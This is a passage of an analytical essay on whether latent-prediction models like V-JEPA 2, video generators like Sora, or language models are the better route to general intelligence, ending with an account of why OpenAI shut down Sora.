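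An encoder trained on real footage could also make prediction easy by representing only the scenery, which differs between clips but stays the same within each one. *MotionJEPA* (2026) addresses a problem of this kind, called temporal feature collapse, so the defences against it are still incomplete.

### Planning with V-JEPA 2

Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. With a small classifier added, it recognised everyday movements in the Something-Something v2 test 77.3% of the time, while the best of three leading image encoders reached 55.4%. It did slightly worse than those encoders on still photographs. The models were trained on different data, but the results suggest that V-JEPA 2 learned something about motion in particular.

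At this stage V-JEPA 2 couldn't predict the results of an action, because it had never received one as input. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of the arm's movements. The new predictor takes a movement and the encoding of a frame, and predicts the encoding of the next frame.

To pick up a cup, the robot needs a photograph of the goal, with the gripper around the cup. The planning program encodes the photograph and the current camera image, draws 800 random movements, and runs the predictor on each. It keeps the movements whose predicted results are closest to the encoded goal and draws new ones similar to them, for ten rounds in total. The robot then makes the best movement, takes a new image, and plans again.

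The researchers tried this in two laboratories that were not in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. The arm reached a target position every time. It gripped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it moved the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, a model that imitates recorded demonstrations, gripped the cup in 15% and the box in none. Oddly, the arm succeeded more often at moving an object than at gripping one, perhaps because the moving task came with extra photographs of the intermediate stages.

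For the dispute about video, the more telling rival is Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, which Assran and colleagues trained further on the same collection of robot recordings. They ran this comparison in one of the laboratories:

| | V-JEPA 2 with actions | Cosmos with actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grip a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grip a box | 20% | 20% |
| Move a cup | 80% | 0% |
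| Move a box | 50% | 0% |
| Planning time per movement | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |

This is strong evidence for LeCun's view. Cosmos had seven billion parameters and had trained on 20 million hours of video, yet it did worse on four of the five tasks and took about 150 times as long to evaluate each candidate movement. With only ten trials per task, eight successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%, but chance is unlikely to explain eight successes against none. Cosmos's slowness is a stronger reason for caution. It could consider only a tenth as many movements, so some of its failures may reflect a limited search rather than poor predictions of what the arm would do. Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos themselves, and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it.

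V-JEPA 2 also needed help to move an object. People supplied photographs of the intermediate stages and tried several camera positions before they found one that worked. LeCun's answer is a hierarchy of world models, of which V-JEPA 2 has only the lowest level. For a trip from his office in New York to Paris, a high-level model would plan to reach the airport, and lower levels would work out how to get downstairs and find a taxi.

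### Surprise at impossible events

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tests what the original V-JEPA learned about objects. It borrows a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at impossible events. The model receives two nearly identical videos, one of which shows something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. For each video, the model predicts the encodings of the coming frames, and the researchers measure how far these are from the encodings of the actual frames. They count the video with the larger error as the model's answer for which one is impossible, so guessing scores 50%.

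V-JEPA scored 98% on one set of videos, 66% on another and 62% on the hardest. VideoMAEv2, which predicts hidden pixels, did barely better than untrained networks, and so did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even a V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of distinct video stayed above 70% on the properties it was tested for. But V-JEPA was close to chance at noticing when objects collided wrongly or passed through each other.

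The comparison with pixel prediction is weaker than it looks. VideoMAEv2 fills in hidden patches, is not a modern video generator, and was trained on different data. The measure of surprise also puts it at a disadvantage. If the car in the earlier example vanished, that would add little to the pixel error already caused by 100 leaves, so a pixel model could have learned that cars don't vanish and still fail the test. The language models, which are now old, had to answer a question in words instead of being scored on surprise. Garrido and colleagues say their results don't show that either kind of model is incapable of intuitive physics.

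They also suggest that an agent may have to handle objects to learn how they interact. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, raises a similar doubt in its title. If that is right, the problem is learning by watching, and it affects latent prediction from video as much as video generation.

### The latent-prediction models of 2026

The clearest progress since then has been in reducing the computation these models need. The model that Maes and colleagues published in March has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than a model built on a large pretrained image encoder, with competitive results on simulated tasks such as pushing a block. Both models predict in latent space, so the speed-up is not evidence against video generators. Errors still build up over long rollouts,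 and the planner needs a new observation after a few steps.

In August, *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) used SIGReg to train a video encoder that matched or beat V-JEPA 2 on the same data with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computing. Training discards 95% of the patches at random, which saves computing and, surprisingly, also improves accuracy. Although LeCun is one of the authors, the method drops the predictor, which is what the "predictive" in "joint-embedding predictive architecture" (JEPA) refers to. It trains the encodings of cropped versions of a clip to match the encoding of the full picture. All the versions cover the same moments, so the encoder isn't trained to predict the future. The paper tests the encoder on recognition, and using it for planning would require adding a predictor.

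These are better and more efficient components, but they are still some way from the agent LeCun describes. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) drew a similar conclusion from preprints that LeCun's circle released in May. It interpreted them as supporting JEPA's target but also showing that current models "stay brittle".

### What defenders of generation can reply

Most video generators no longer predict pixels directly. Wan's transformer predicts a latent with 1/46 as many numbers as the clip, and in the robot test, Cosmos also planned by comparing latents. V-JEPA 2's encoding is larger than these latents. It holds about 360,000 numbers for each frame of 256 by 256 pixels, more than the roughly 197,000 in the frame itself.

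The two therefore differ in what their latents must keep rather than in size. A generator's decoder has to rebuild the leaves from the latent, so the latent must keep them and the transformer must predict them, whereas JEPA's encoder can leave them out. It is uncertain how much this helps a large network, because a generator may use some of its capacity on leaves and still learn all it needs about the car. In that case, LeCun's argument is about efficiency, which would be enough to make generation a detour but not a dead end. He went further in Paris, saying that the idea of a generative model "does not work in the real world". *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies his architecture to self-driving cars, states only that it is unclear whether realistic generators can benefit planning.

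People can also inspect a generated video. If a robot drops a cup, an engineer can watch the model's predicted future and see whether the mistake was already there. With V-JEPA 2, the engineer has only the 360,000 numbers. Probes can recover some of what they contain, as Maes and colleagues did for physical quantities, but each probe recovers only what it was trained to detect. Any agent with a camera can also practise in generated video, whereas a latent world model suits only agents that work with its encodings.

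Some researchers combine latent prediction with video generation. *VR-JEPA* (Ma, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for visual puzzles in which a predictor based on V-JEPA produces a sequence of encodings and a version of Wan generates a video that follows it. On 500 puzzles of 100 types, its success rate was 56.0%, against 50.3% for the generator without this guidance. Other hybrids listed in the paper use V-JEPA to pick the most plausible of several generated videos, or feed its features into the generator. In all of these, latent prediction improves the generated video. This counts in favour of latent prediction, but it doesn't show whether learning to generate video would improve a latent predictor.

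### Objectives and names

Part of the disagreement is about what should be called a "world model". 雷峰网 counts four camps that claim the term, including LeCun's JEPA and video generators such as Sora and Genie. LeCun defines a world model as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention. Genie 4 would meet that definition, but LeCun adds that the model must predict in an abstract space. This requirement is a hypothesis about what works, and including it in the definition is not evidence for it.

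The word "generative" is also confusing. Zidan and colleagues describe JEPA as a shift from generative to predictive learning, but a video generator also predicts when it continues a clip. A JEPA that samples from a probability distribution over future encodings, as *VJEPA* would allow, is a generative model of encodings in the ordinary statistical sense.

Even if both sides agreed on terms, they would still disagree about whether a network learns more that is useful for acting when its training objective requires it to keep enough detail to redraw the scene or when the objective lets it discard that detail. A fair test would require training two networks of the same size on the same video with the same computing budget, then giving both the same robot data and the same search time. Neither the robot test nor the test of intuitive physics held all of these equal.

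## The view that language-based reasoning models are enough

Hassabis and LeCun disagree about the value of predicting pixels, but both think that scaling up language models won't be enough for general intelligence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks it will. In an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, shortly after OpenAI decided to give up video generation, he said that there had been a debate about how far text models could go and that OpenAI had "definitively answered that question — it is going to go to AGI".

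"Text models" is a loose name for what Brockman meant, since the GPT series also handles speech and images. OpenAI kept image generation in ChatGPT because it runs on the GPT architecture. Sora, he said, was on "a different branch of the tech tree" because its developers built it in a very different way. His distinction is therefore between what one model can learn to do and what needs a second model of another type, rather than between words and pictures. His reason for setting Sora apart presumably wouldn't apply to a GPT model that generated video.

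### Two claims in one interview

Brockman claimed that the GPT series will reach AGI. He also argued that OpenAI should put the series first because computing power is scarce. He said the choice was about "sequencing and timing" and not about which kind of model matters more. OpenAI's top priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and he didn't expect to have enough computing power even for those two.

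Either claim could be true without the other. A company short of chips might have to choose between video and language models even if both were equally good routes to AGI. With enough chips, OpenAI could have kept Sora and still been right that AGI didn't require it.

The claim about priorities is easier to believe, since Brockman knows what OpenAI's models cost and what its customers ask for. That claim alone would be enough to make Sora a detour for OpenAI. The technical claim rested partly on models that OpenAI had not yet released, so outsiders couldn't check it.

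It also depends on what Brockman means by AGI. He expects, within a couple of years, an AI that can do "almost any intellectual task of how you use your computer", and he put OpenAI 70–80% of the way there. A system could meet that standard without being able to load a dishwasher. If general intelligence also includes physical tasks, a large part of the problem would remain even if Brockman is right about AGI in his sense.

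Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by betting on text models. Brockman answered "absolutely, yes" and said a lab has to make a bet.

The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* lists several researchers who favour other approaches, though not all of their objections to language models support video models. François Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and rates current language models very low by that measure. Richard Sutton and David Silver want systems to learn from their own experience instead of from human knowledge. Both criticisms apply equally to a network trained on recorded video.

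### Anthropic's abstention

Anthropic sells animation without a video generation model. Its *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026) introduced Claude Motion, in which Claude writes code that moves text, charts and shapes. Anthropic presents this as an advantage because users can change any word, number or timing afterwards. Customers who want more can open the result in other companies' products, including Runway's.

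Anthropic's leaders have mostly explained its focus in commercial terms. In March 2025 its chief product officer, Mike Krieger, said that the company wanted "to help people get work done". PYMNTS's *Anthropic CPO* reported this under a headline saying that Anthropic wasn't interested in hardware or consumer entertainment. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in June and gave most of the credit to its early focus on business customers. But a company could skip video simply because it sells to businesses, whatever it thought video models learn about the world.

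Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a more scientific account in February 2026, in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He still holds the view he set out in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He thinks clever methods matter little compared with the amount of computing power, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working at larger scale. The hypothesis wasn't specifically about language models, and it doesn't rule out video, which is plentiful and has a training objective that can also scale. Amodei favors language models because scaling them keeps working and supposed barriers have tended to disappear as they grew.

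### From text to automated research

The argument for language models starts from the fact that people have already described much of the world in writing. Textbooks state physical laws, repair manuals give the order in which to remove parts, and accident reports record what happened when someone followed the wrong order. To predict such text well, a model has to learn much of what the text describes. Peebles makes the same kind of argument about video, and the experiment with simulated planets is a reason to doubt both.

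Reinforcement learning is supposed to turn this knowledge into skill. According to Brockman, OpenAI started with mathematics and programming because they offer "a perfect verifier", a reliable way to check whether an answer is right. In a simple version of the method, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so a model that solves a problem in two of eight attempts averages 0.25. The training program then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the steps in the wrong attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.25. Habits that often lead to right answers, such as checking a calculation, become more common without anyone having to show the model a solution.

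If all eight attempts fail, every attempt scores the average and the model learns nothing from them. The model therefore has to start out good enough to succeed occasionally. This is one reason Brockman thinks better pretraining, the earlier stage of learning from a huge body of data, makes all the later stages easier.

Amodei said that scores on mathematics contests rise "log-linearly" with the length of this training, and that Anthropic sees the same pattern on many other tasks. This means each doubling of the training adds about the same number of points. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours adds 5 points, the next 5 points take another 2,000 hours and the 5 after that take 4,000. Progress is predictable but requires more and more training, so a laboratory that believes in this curve will be reluctant to use its chips for anything else.

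Many important tasks have no perfect way to check the result. Amodei's examples are planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel. He is almost certain that models will learn to do these tasks anyway, because he already sees training on checkable tasks improve performance on others. He compares this with early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and generalised much better. He expects a similar improvement in generalisation once reinforcement learning covers enough kinds of task.

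The comparison is more encouraging for office work than for physical work, because the tasks on which a computer can check millions of attempts are mostly done on a computer. It is easy to check whether a robot has poured the tea, but each attempt takes time and may break the pot.

The last step is to let the models do the research. Brockman described an automated researcher, planned for autumn 2026, that would do everything one of OpenAI's research scientists does. People would supervise it much as they would a junior colleague. Amodei expects progress in everything else to speed up too once AI models are building the next ones. In February he put the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier, and expected it to keep growing.

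Language models might also be enough in a second sense, by building whatever else general intelligence needs, including models trained on video. Suppose it needs a component trained on video that would take four years to develop at today's pace of research. A laboratory that starts on it now would finish in four years, while one that first spends two years automating research and then works four times as fast would finish in three. In this example, waiting is faster if automation more than doubles the pace.

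But suppose that two of the four years are spent on robot trials that software can't speed up. The laboratory that waits then needs two years to automate, two for the trials, and some time for the rest, so it finishes later however much automation speeds up the remaining work. Amodei alluded to this kind of limit when he mentioned Amdahl's law, the principle that the part of a job you can't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go.

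### Results in science and software

Language-based systems now do original work in physics as well as in convex optimisation, the field Peebles mentioned. By April 2026, an OpenAI model had solved in 12 hours a physics problem that a physicist had been working on for some time. According to Brockman, the physicist had thought humanity might never solve it.

Language models have also become better at programming. One of Brockman's colleagues, who writes low-level systems code, couldn't get earlier models to do that work. By April he could give a model a design document, and it would write the program, add ways to measure its performance, find the slow parts and improve them until the program was what he had hoped for. Amodei said in February that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code. Claude even wrote GPU kernels, the finely tuned programs that run directly on AI chips.

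This is good evidence that predicting tokens and then practising on checkable problems produces reasoning, and strong evidence against the view that a model must watch the world before it can think. We can infer less from it about physical competence. People had already described the physical situation in symbols before the model saw the physics problem, and a program's mistakes come back as error messages, which are also text. The model did not have to judge how far away something was or how hard to grip it in either case.

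It is also hard to say how much of the success comes from text. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish full accounts of their training data, and their models accept images. A GPT model's results therefore reflect its whole training process, and outsiders can't measure how much images or video contributed, if they did. Finding out whether adding video helps a language model at all requires direct experiments.

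### Finding a board in a list of moves

One common objection to language models is that they learn which symbols tend to follow which, without representing what the symbols refer to. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a small scale with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

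Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board, only 60 symbols for the squares where players can place discs. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorized games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

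They then trained probes to read the board from the network's activations. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, while similar probes on an untrained network misclassified about a quarter. To test whether the network used this information, they edited the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. The network's predictions tended to change to moves that would be legal on the edited board, which showed that it was using the board state it had inferred.

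These probes were small neural networks, so they may have worked out part of the board themselves rather than reading it from the model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed most of that doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that Othello-GPT records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A much simpler probe, which only weights and adds the activations, could read the board accurately when they used those categories. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test with seven types of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and also found evidence that such models work out the board.

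### Good directions from a bad map

Othello-GPT's near-perfect record of legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it appears. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues for stricter tests, using the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random will almost always make a legal move, even without any information about the board.

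Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained transformers on lists that gave a starting point, a destination and the turns in between, such as north, then north-west, then east. One transformer learned from shortest routes and another from random routes. When the first was given pairs of places it had not seen together, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

The stricter test compares two rides that have reached the same corner and are going to the same place. Any route possible for one is possible for the other, so a network with a coherent map should treat them alike. The transformer trained on shortest routes did so only about 10% of the time. The researchers also drew the street map implied by each network's routes, and the maps contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed above other streets.

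The fault showed up when the researchers forced detours, much like the unexpected obstacles that real drivers and other agents face. They replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest, with a 10% chance at each turn. The transformer trained on shortest routes then produced a valid route only 6% of the time.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the same kinds of transformer in *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026) and, contrary to the earlier verdict, found an accurate map in the one trained on random routes. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's activations, and when they edited the activations to change the taxi's location, the model usually made the correct turn for the new one.

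The network failed to keep track of where it was on the map. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a space too small to keep them fully separate, so its encodings of different places overlap. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far off, the signal for the true position weakens, and the network can mistake one intersection for another. Many of these mistakes do no harm because intersections with the same legal turns have similar encodings. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the true position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

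The transformer trained on shortest routes came out as badly as before:

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn | almost 100% | almost 100% | Vafa and colleagues |
| Treats two rides at the same corner alike | 10% | 50% | Vafa and colleagues |
| Valid route with 10% hostile detours | 6% | 100% | Vafa and colleagues |
| Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% | Beckmann and colleagues |
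| Streets a probe could recover | 23.5% | 89.2% | Beckmann and colleagues |

The two networks also differ in size, but the pattern fits what Vafa and colleagues found in Othello. A network trained on championship games failed their tests, while one trained on random games did well. Expert players and efficient drivers rarely make bad moves or wrong turns, so their records contain few examples of what happens after one.

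This is a reason to worry about relying on text alone, because people mostly write down what worked. Reinforcement learning may help, since a model that practises gets feedback on its own mistakes. That is an extrapolation from small networks in worlds with fixed rules, where the symbols determine everything that happens. The same limit applies to the encouraging results from Othello.

LeCun's idea also gets some support from another network that Beckmann and colleagues tested, which had to predict its next latent state as well as the next turn. The probe recovered 94.8% of the streets from this network, compared with 81.9% from a network of the same size trained only on turns. Latent prediction can therefore improve a world model learned from symbols, without any video.

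### Robots and spatial tasks

Turns and board positions are easy to write down, but much physical skill is not, and LeCun's and Li's objections to language models are strongest there. For example, a model that can write a GPU kernel may still be unable to tell whether a sofa will fit through a door.

Amodei told Patel he thought robotics would follow perhaps a year or two after AI could match human experts at a computer. He said a model could train on many video games, on simulated robots or on controlling computer screens, and then generalise to real machines. It might also learn to use an unfamiliar robot from experience, as a person does.

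A transformer can in principle control a robot, since it can output movements as tokens just as it outputs a taxi's turns. V-JEPA 2 needed few robot recordings to learn what an arm's movements do, but only because it had already been trained on a vast amount of video. Amodei's reply works only if a language model's general knowledge, plus practice in games and simulators, can replace most of that video training.

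It also implies that language alone is not enough. Games and robot simulations are worlds to practise in, so Amodei accepts part of the simulator claim. But the simulator doesn't have to be a video generator. A conventional game engine, with rules written by programmers, would do if the skills carried over.

Brockman declared the debate over text models settled, but in the same interview he said that OpenAI was continuing the Sora research programme for robotics.

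## The view that video generation is a commercial detour, and the case of OpenAI's Sora

By April 2026, when Brockman explained why OpenAI had dropped Sora, critics had been calling AI video a distraction for half a year. In late September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos inside its Meta AI app. OpenAI followed on September 30 with the Sora app, where people could put their own faces into generated clips and scroll through clips by others. O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*, reported fears that a flood of "AI slop" would harm the public by crowding out human creativity and making it harder to know what is true. Other critics asked why companies that said they were building general intelligence were making such apps.

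### The charge and Altman's reply

AI companies had raised money by promising machines that would rival human intelligence and perhaps cure diseases. Griffin (2025) complained in *Our AI leaders promised us cures for diseases and even computer gods* that two of these companies had apparently put off that mission to supply more short videos.

The computer scientist Cal Newport went further in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, arguing that a company that still expected its technology to soon run large parts of the economy wouldn't bother with "selling ads against deep fake videos". He took the app as a sign that OpenAI had found its language models less powerful than it had hoped.

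Newport's argument is weaker than Griffin's. A company that expects to build AGI but can't yet pay for the chips has good reason to want quick revenue. Language models also hadn't stalled, since they have gone on to do original work in mathematics and physics. Griffin's complaint doesn't depend on whether they had stalled, because a company can be right about AGI and still waste chips on video.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the critics in a post that Griffin quotes. He wrote that OpenAI mostly needed capital to build AI that can do science, and that it was focused on AGI "with almost all of our research effort". He said it was also nice to show people new products, make them smile and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need". He added that ChatGPT had met similar doubts when it came out.

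Altman's promise was weaker than it may seem, because "research effort" doesn't include the chips that produce videos for users. OpenAI could have put nearly all its research into AGI and still spent a great deal of computing power on Sora. It is also unclear whether he counted the Sora team's work as AGI research. He could have, since OpenAI's launch post said that world simulation would be critical for training AI that deeply understands the physical world.

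Outsiders could not check the proportion. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates OpenAI's compute spending, listed an earlier version, Sora Turbo, among four significant models that OpenAI released or announced between early 2024 and early 2025. But Epoch had to estimate even GPT-4.5's training cost from the likely cluster size, the length of the run and the price of renting chips.

The comparison with ChatGPT is also weak. ChatGPT ran on the language models OpenAI was already developing as its route to AGI, so improving the product largely meant improving those models. Sora was a separate kind of model, and money spent improving it did not automatically improve GPT.

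### When a video product pays for itself

Altman's point about money can still answer Griffin's complaint if there is enough money. A simple formula with made-up numbers shows how much that is.

Suppose that a unit of compute spent on a laboratory's main line of research raises general capability by 1. A unit spent on video raises it by $t$ directly, and earns enough to buy $r$ further units for the main line. Video is then a detour when

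$$t+r<1$$

If $t$ is 0.1 and $r$ is 0.5, a unit spent on video returns 0.6, and the laboratory would have done better not to work on video. If $r$ is 1.2, the unit returns 1.3, and video speeds up the main research even though it teaches the laboratory almost nothing. With $t$ at 0.1, the break-even $r$ is 0.9, so a video product can lose a little money and still be worthwhile. If it recovers only half its costs, what the laboratory learns from it must be worth the other half.

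Here $r$ is measured in chips, not money. If the laboratory can turn only half its video earnings into extra compute, an $r$ of 1.2 falls to 0.6 and the total falls to 0.7, so the product is a detour even though it is profitable.

The formula omits several things, and option value is probably the most important. Nobody knows $t$. Suppose there is a 95% chance that it is 0.1 and a 5% chance that general intelligence needs video, in which case having a team ready is worth 10. The average value of $t$ is then about 0.6, and video is worth funding even with an $r$ of 0.5. Two people could agree on how much Sora earned and still disagree about whether it was a detour, because only one of them takes the 5% chance seriously. However, a small research group may be enough to keep that option open, without an app that has a million users.

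Some good researchers want to work on video and will leave a laboratory that won't let them, but those who work on video are not working on the laboratory's main research. An impressive product may attract investors, and an embarrassing one may put them off. All of these factors affected Sora, some in its favor and some against it.

### What Sora cost and what it earned

The fullest account of Sora is Jin and Toonkel's (2026) Wall Street Journal investigation, *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*. Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles, friends from their PhDs at Berkeley, joined OpenAI in early 2023 to build models that could simulate the physical world. The company placed their work in a world simulation team under Aditya Ramesh, separate from the core research team that built the language models. The team was so secretive that some former employees called it a startup within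 a startup.

In spring 2025 Meta tried to hire Peebles. OpenAI gave him a raise, and he went on to oversee a new video model and the app. OpenAI's researchers could see on an internal dashboard how many chips each group had. Sora's allocation surprised some of them, because video neither made much money nor improved the language models.

The app reached the top of Apple's App Store within a week, although people needed an invitation to join, and it passed a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. But monthly downloads had dropped 45% by January. The number of users also fell, from a peak of roughly a million soon after launch to under 500,000, according to data from the analytics company Similarweb that Jin and Toonkel cite.

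Serving those users was expensive. Forbes published the best-known estimate of the running costs, and Windows Central reproduces its arithmetic. An analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald estimated that a ten-second clip cost OpenAI about $1.30. If Sora had 4.5 million users and a quarter of them made ten clips a day, OpenAI would have spent nearly $15 million a day on 11.3 million clips, or $5.4 billion a year. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* warned that the estimate rested on "several moving targets", including chip prices, efficiency and the number of users.

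Jin and Toonkel give a far lower figure, from a person familiar with the matter who told them that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day. The number of users can explain most of the difference. With 500,000 users instead of 4.5 million, Forbes's method gives about $1.6 million a day. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* recalls that OpenAI also limited free users to six clips a day late in 2025, and using six clips instead of ten brings the result to just under $1 million. The close match is partly luck, since one figure is a cost and the other a loss, but it makes the lower figure believable for Sora's last months. The $15 million looks like an estimate for a much more popular app than the one OpenAI ended up with.

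The pricing made the problem worse. According to Newport, ChatGPT's $20 plan allowed up to 50 low-resolution clips a month. At $1.30 a clip, a subscriber who used the whole allowance would have cost OpenAI $65, though low-resolution clips may have been cheaper to make. On October 30, a month after the launch, Peebles called the economics "completely unsustainable". eWeek's *Bill Peebles Leaves OpenAI After Sora Shutdown* (2026) notes that OpenAI has never published a detailed breakdown of Sora's costs.

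Sora's revenue is even less certain. An automated summary by Summify attributes to TechCrunch a lifetime total of $2.1 million. If Sora lost $1 million a day for the 175 days between the app's launch and the announcement of its closure, $r$ would be about 0.01. The revenue total probably leaves out a lot, because *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* traces most of Sora's revenue to people who paid for ChatGPT subscriptions. Even with fifty times the revenue and the same loss, $r$ would have been below 0.4, so Sora's contribution to research would have had to be more than 60% as valuable as the same compute spent on language models.

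Between December 2025 and March 2026, an observer could reasonably have expected $r$ to rise. In December, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora videos, become a major customer of OpenAI and invest $1 billion, which would have covered nearly three years of losses at $1 million a day. By March, OpenAI was also piloting a version for businesses, which Disney expected to use for marketing campaigns and special effects as early as that spring. But the investment wouldn't have been revenue, because OpenAI would have given up shares for it, and OpenAI could have raised money by selling shares without making any videos.

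### The closure

While OpenAI was negotiating with Disney, it was losing ground to competitors. Google's Gemini 3 had beaten its models on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic was winning over programmers and corporate customers. In December Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. A press report reposted by the blogger Jonathan Low (2025) describes a longer struggle inside the company, in which Fidji Simo, who led its product work, and chief financial officer Sarah Friar pushed for more resources for ChatGPT.

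The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report based partly on interviews with ten current and former employees, says OpenAI researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits. Those who didn't work on language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. People working on Sora and on DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, felt neglected.

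This seems to contradict Jin and Toonkel, whose sources were surprised by how many chips Sora had. The accounts could both be accurate, since those sources seem to have been surprised before the app's launch, and the complaints seem to come from the months after it. It is also normal for a team to feel short of chips while its colleagues think it has too many.

In mid-March 2026, Simo told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. On March 24, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. The app and website closed on April 26, and the service that let other companies use the model was due to close on September 24.

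OpenAI first planned to keep selling video through ChatGPT, and the Sora team was about to start training a new model for this. OpenAI cancelled the training after working out what it would cost. The company also needed chips for a language model code-named Spud, which was weeks from completion. Jin and Toonkel report that OpenAI wanted the chips to run the coding and business products that would use Spud. Much of the compute freed by ending Sora therefore went to serving other customers, and only some of it, if any, went to research.

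OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Sora 2 Pro had fallen to 19th place on the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's leaderboard of video generators, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google, so staying in the market would have meant paying to catch up. Celebrities' estates had complained about unauthorised videos users made of public figures, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Many Disney executives learned of the decision less than an hour before the announcement. The investment fell through before any money changed hands.

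Altman praised employees for accepting "difficult trade-offs". A spokeswoman said the company was assigning compute to wherever it "drives the most long-term economic value". This test differs from the one Altman used in October, when he defended Sora as a way to help pay for AGI. A company that ranks projects by the money they bring in considers $r$ and may overlook $t$, unless it counts AGI itself as part of the long-term value.

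### What became of the research

OpenAI gave up the product but kept the team's research going for robotics, at least at first. Peebles left within weeks. Peters quotes his April 17 farewell note in *OpenAI's former Sora boss is leaving*. In the note, Peebles thanked Altman and other leaders for letting his team pursue ideas away from "the company's mainline roadmap". He wrote that it is tempting to "mode collapse to the most important thing", using a machine-learning term for when a generative model ends up producing only a few kinds of output. He thought a research laboratory could thrive in the long run only by "cultivating entropy", which seems to have meant keeping a variety of projects going.

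OpenAI's history gives this option-value argument some support. ChatGPT began as a research preview, and few people expected it to become the company's main business. But the argument applies to any unusual project, so it gives a reason to fund some research outside a company's main focus without favoring video in particular. Peebles also had an obvious interest in the answer.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported that Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI for Science, also announced his departure the same day. Weil said the company was spreading his group across its other research teams. This is a little at odds with Altman's October reply, which gave AI for science as the purpose of raising the capital, although the work may well have continued elsewhere in the company.

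On May 31 Altman announced that Ramesh's world simulation research had grown into a new team, OpenAI Robotics. On November 13, 166 days later, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that OpenAI had disbanded the team, moving the researchers into its main research organisation and the hardware and applied staff into its product division. OpenAI told Shao that its researchers had assumed at the start of the year that the best way to make progress in robotics was to build on models such as Sora, but had since found that they could apply general models, including GPT-6 Astra, directly to robots.

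宋 (2026) reports in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* that the team originally planned for a Sora-style video model to acquire physical intuition, which researchers would then transfer to a robot's policy, but OpenAI skipped the video step. 宋 adds that a month before the reorganisation, Nvidia researchers tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated robot tasks without training it further for them. It succeeded in 74.8% of attempts with the best software set-up and 66.3% when it produced the movements directly. The specialised policy 宋 compares it with succeeded in 51%.

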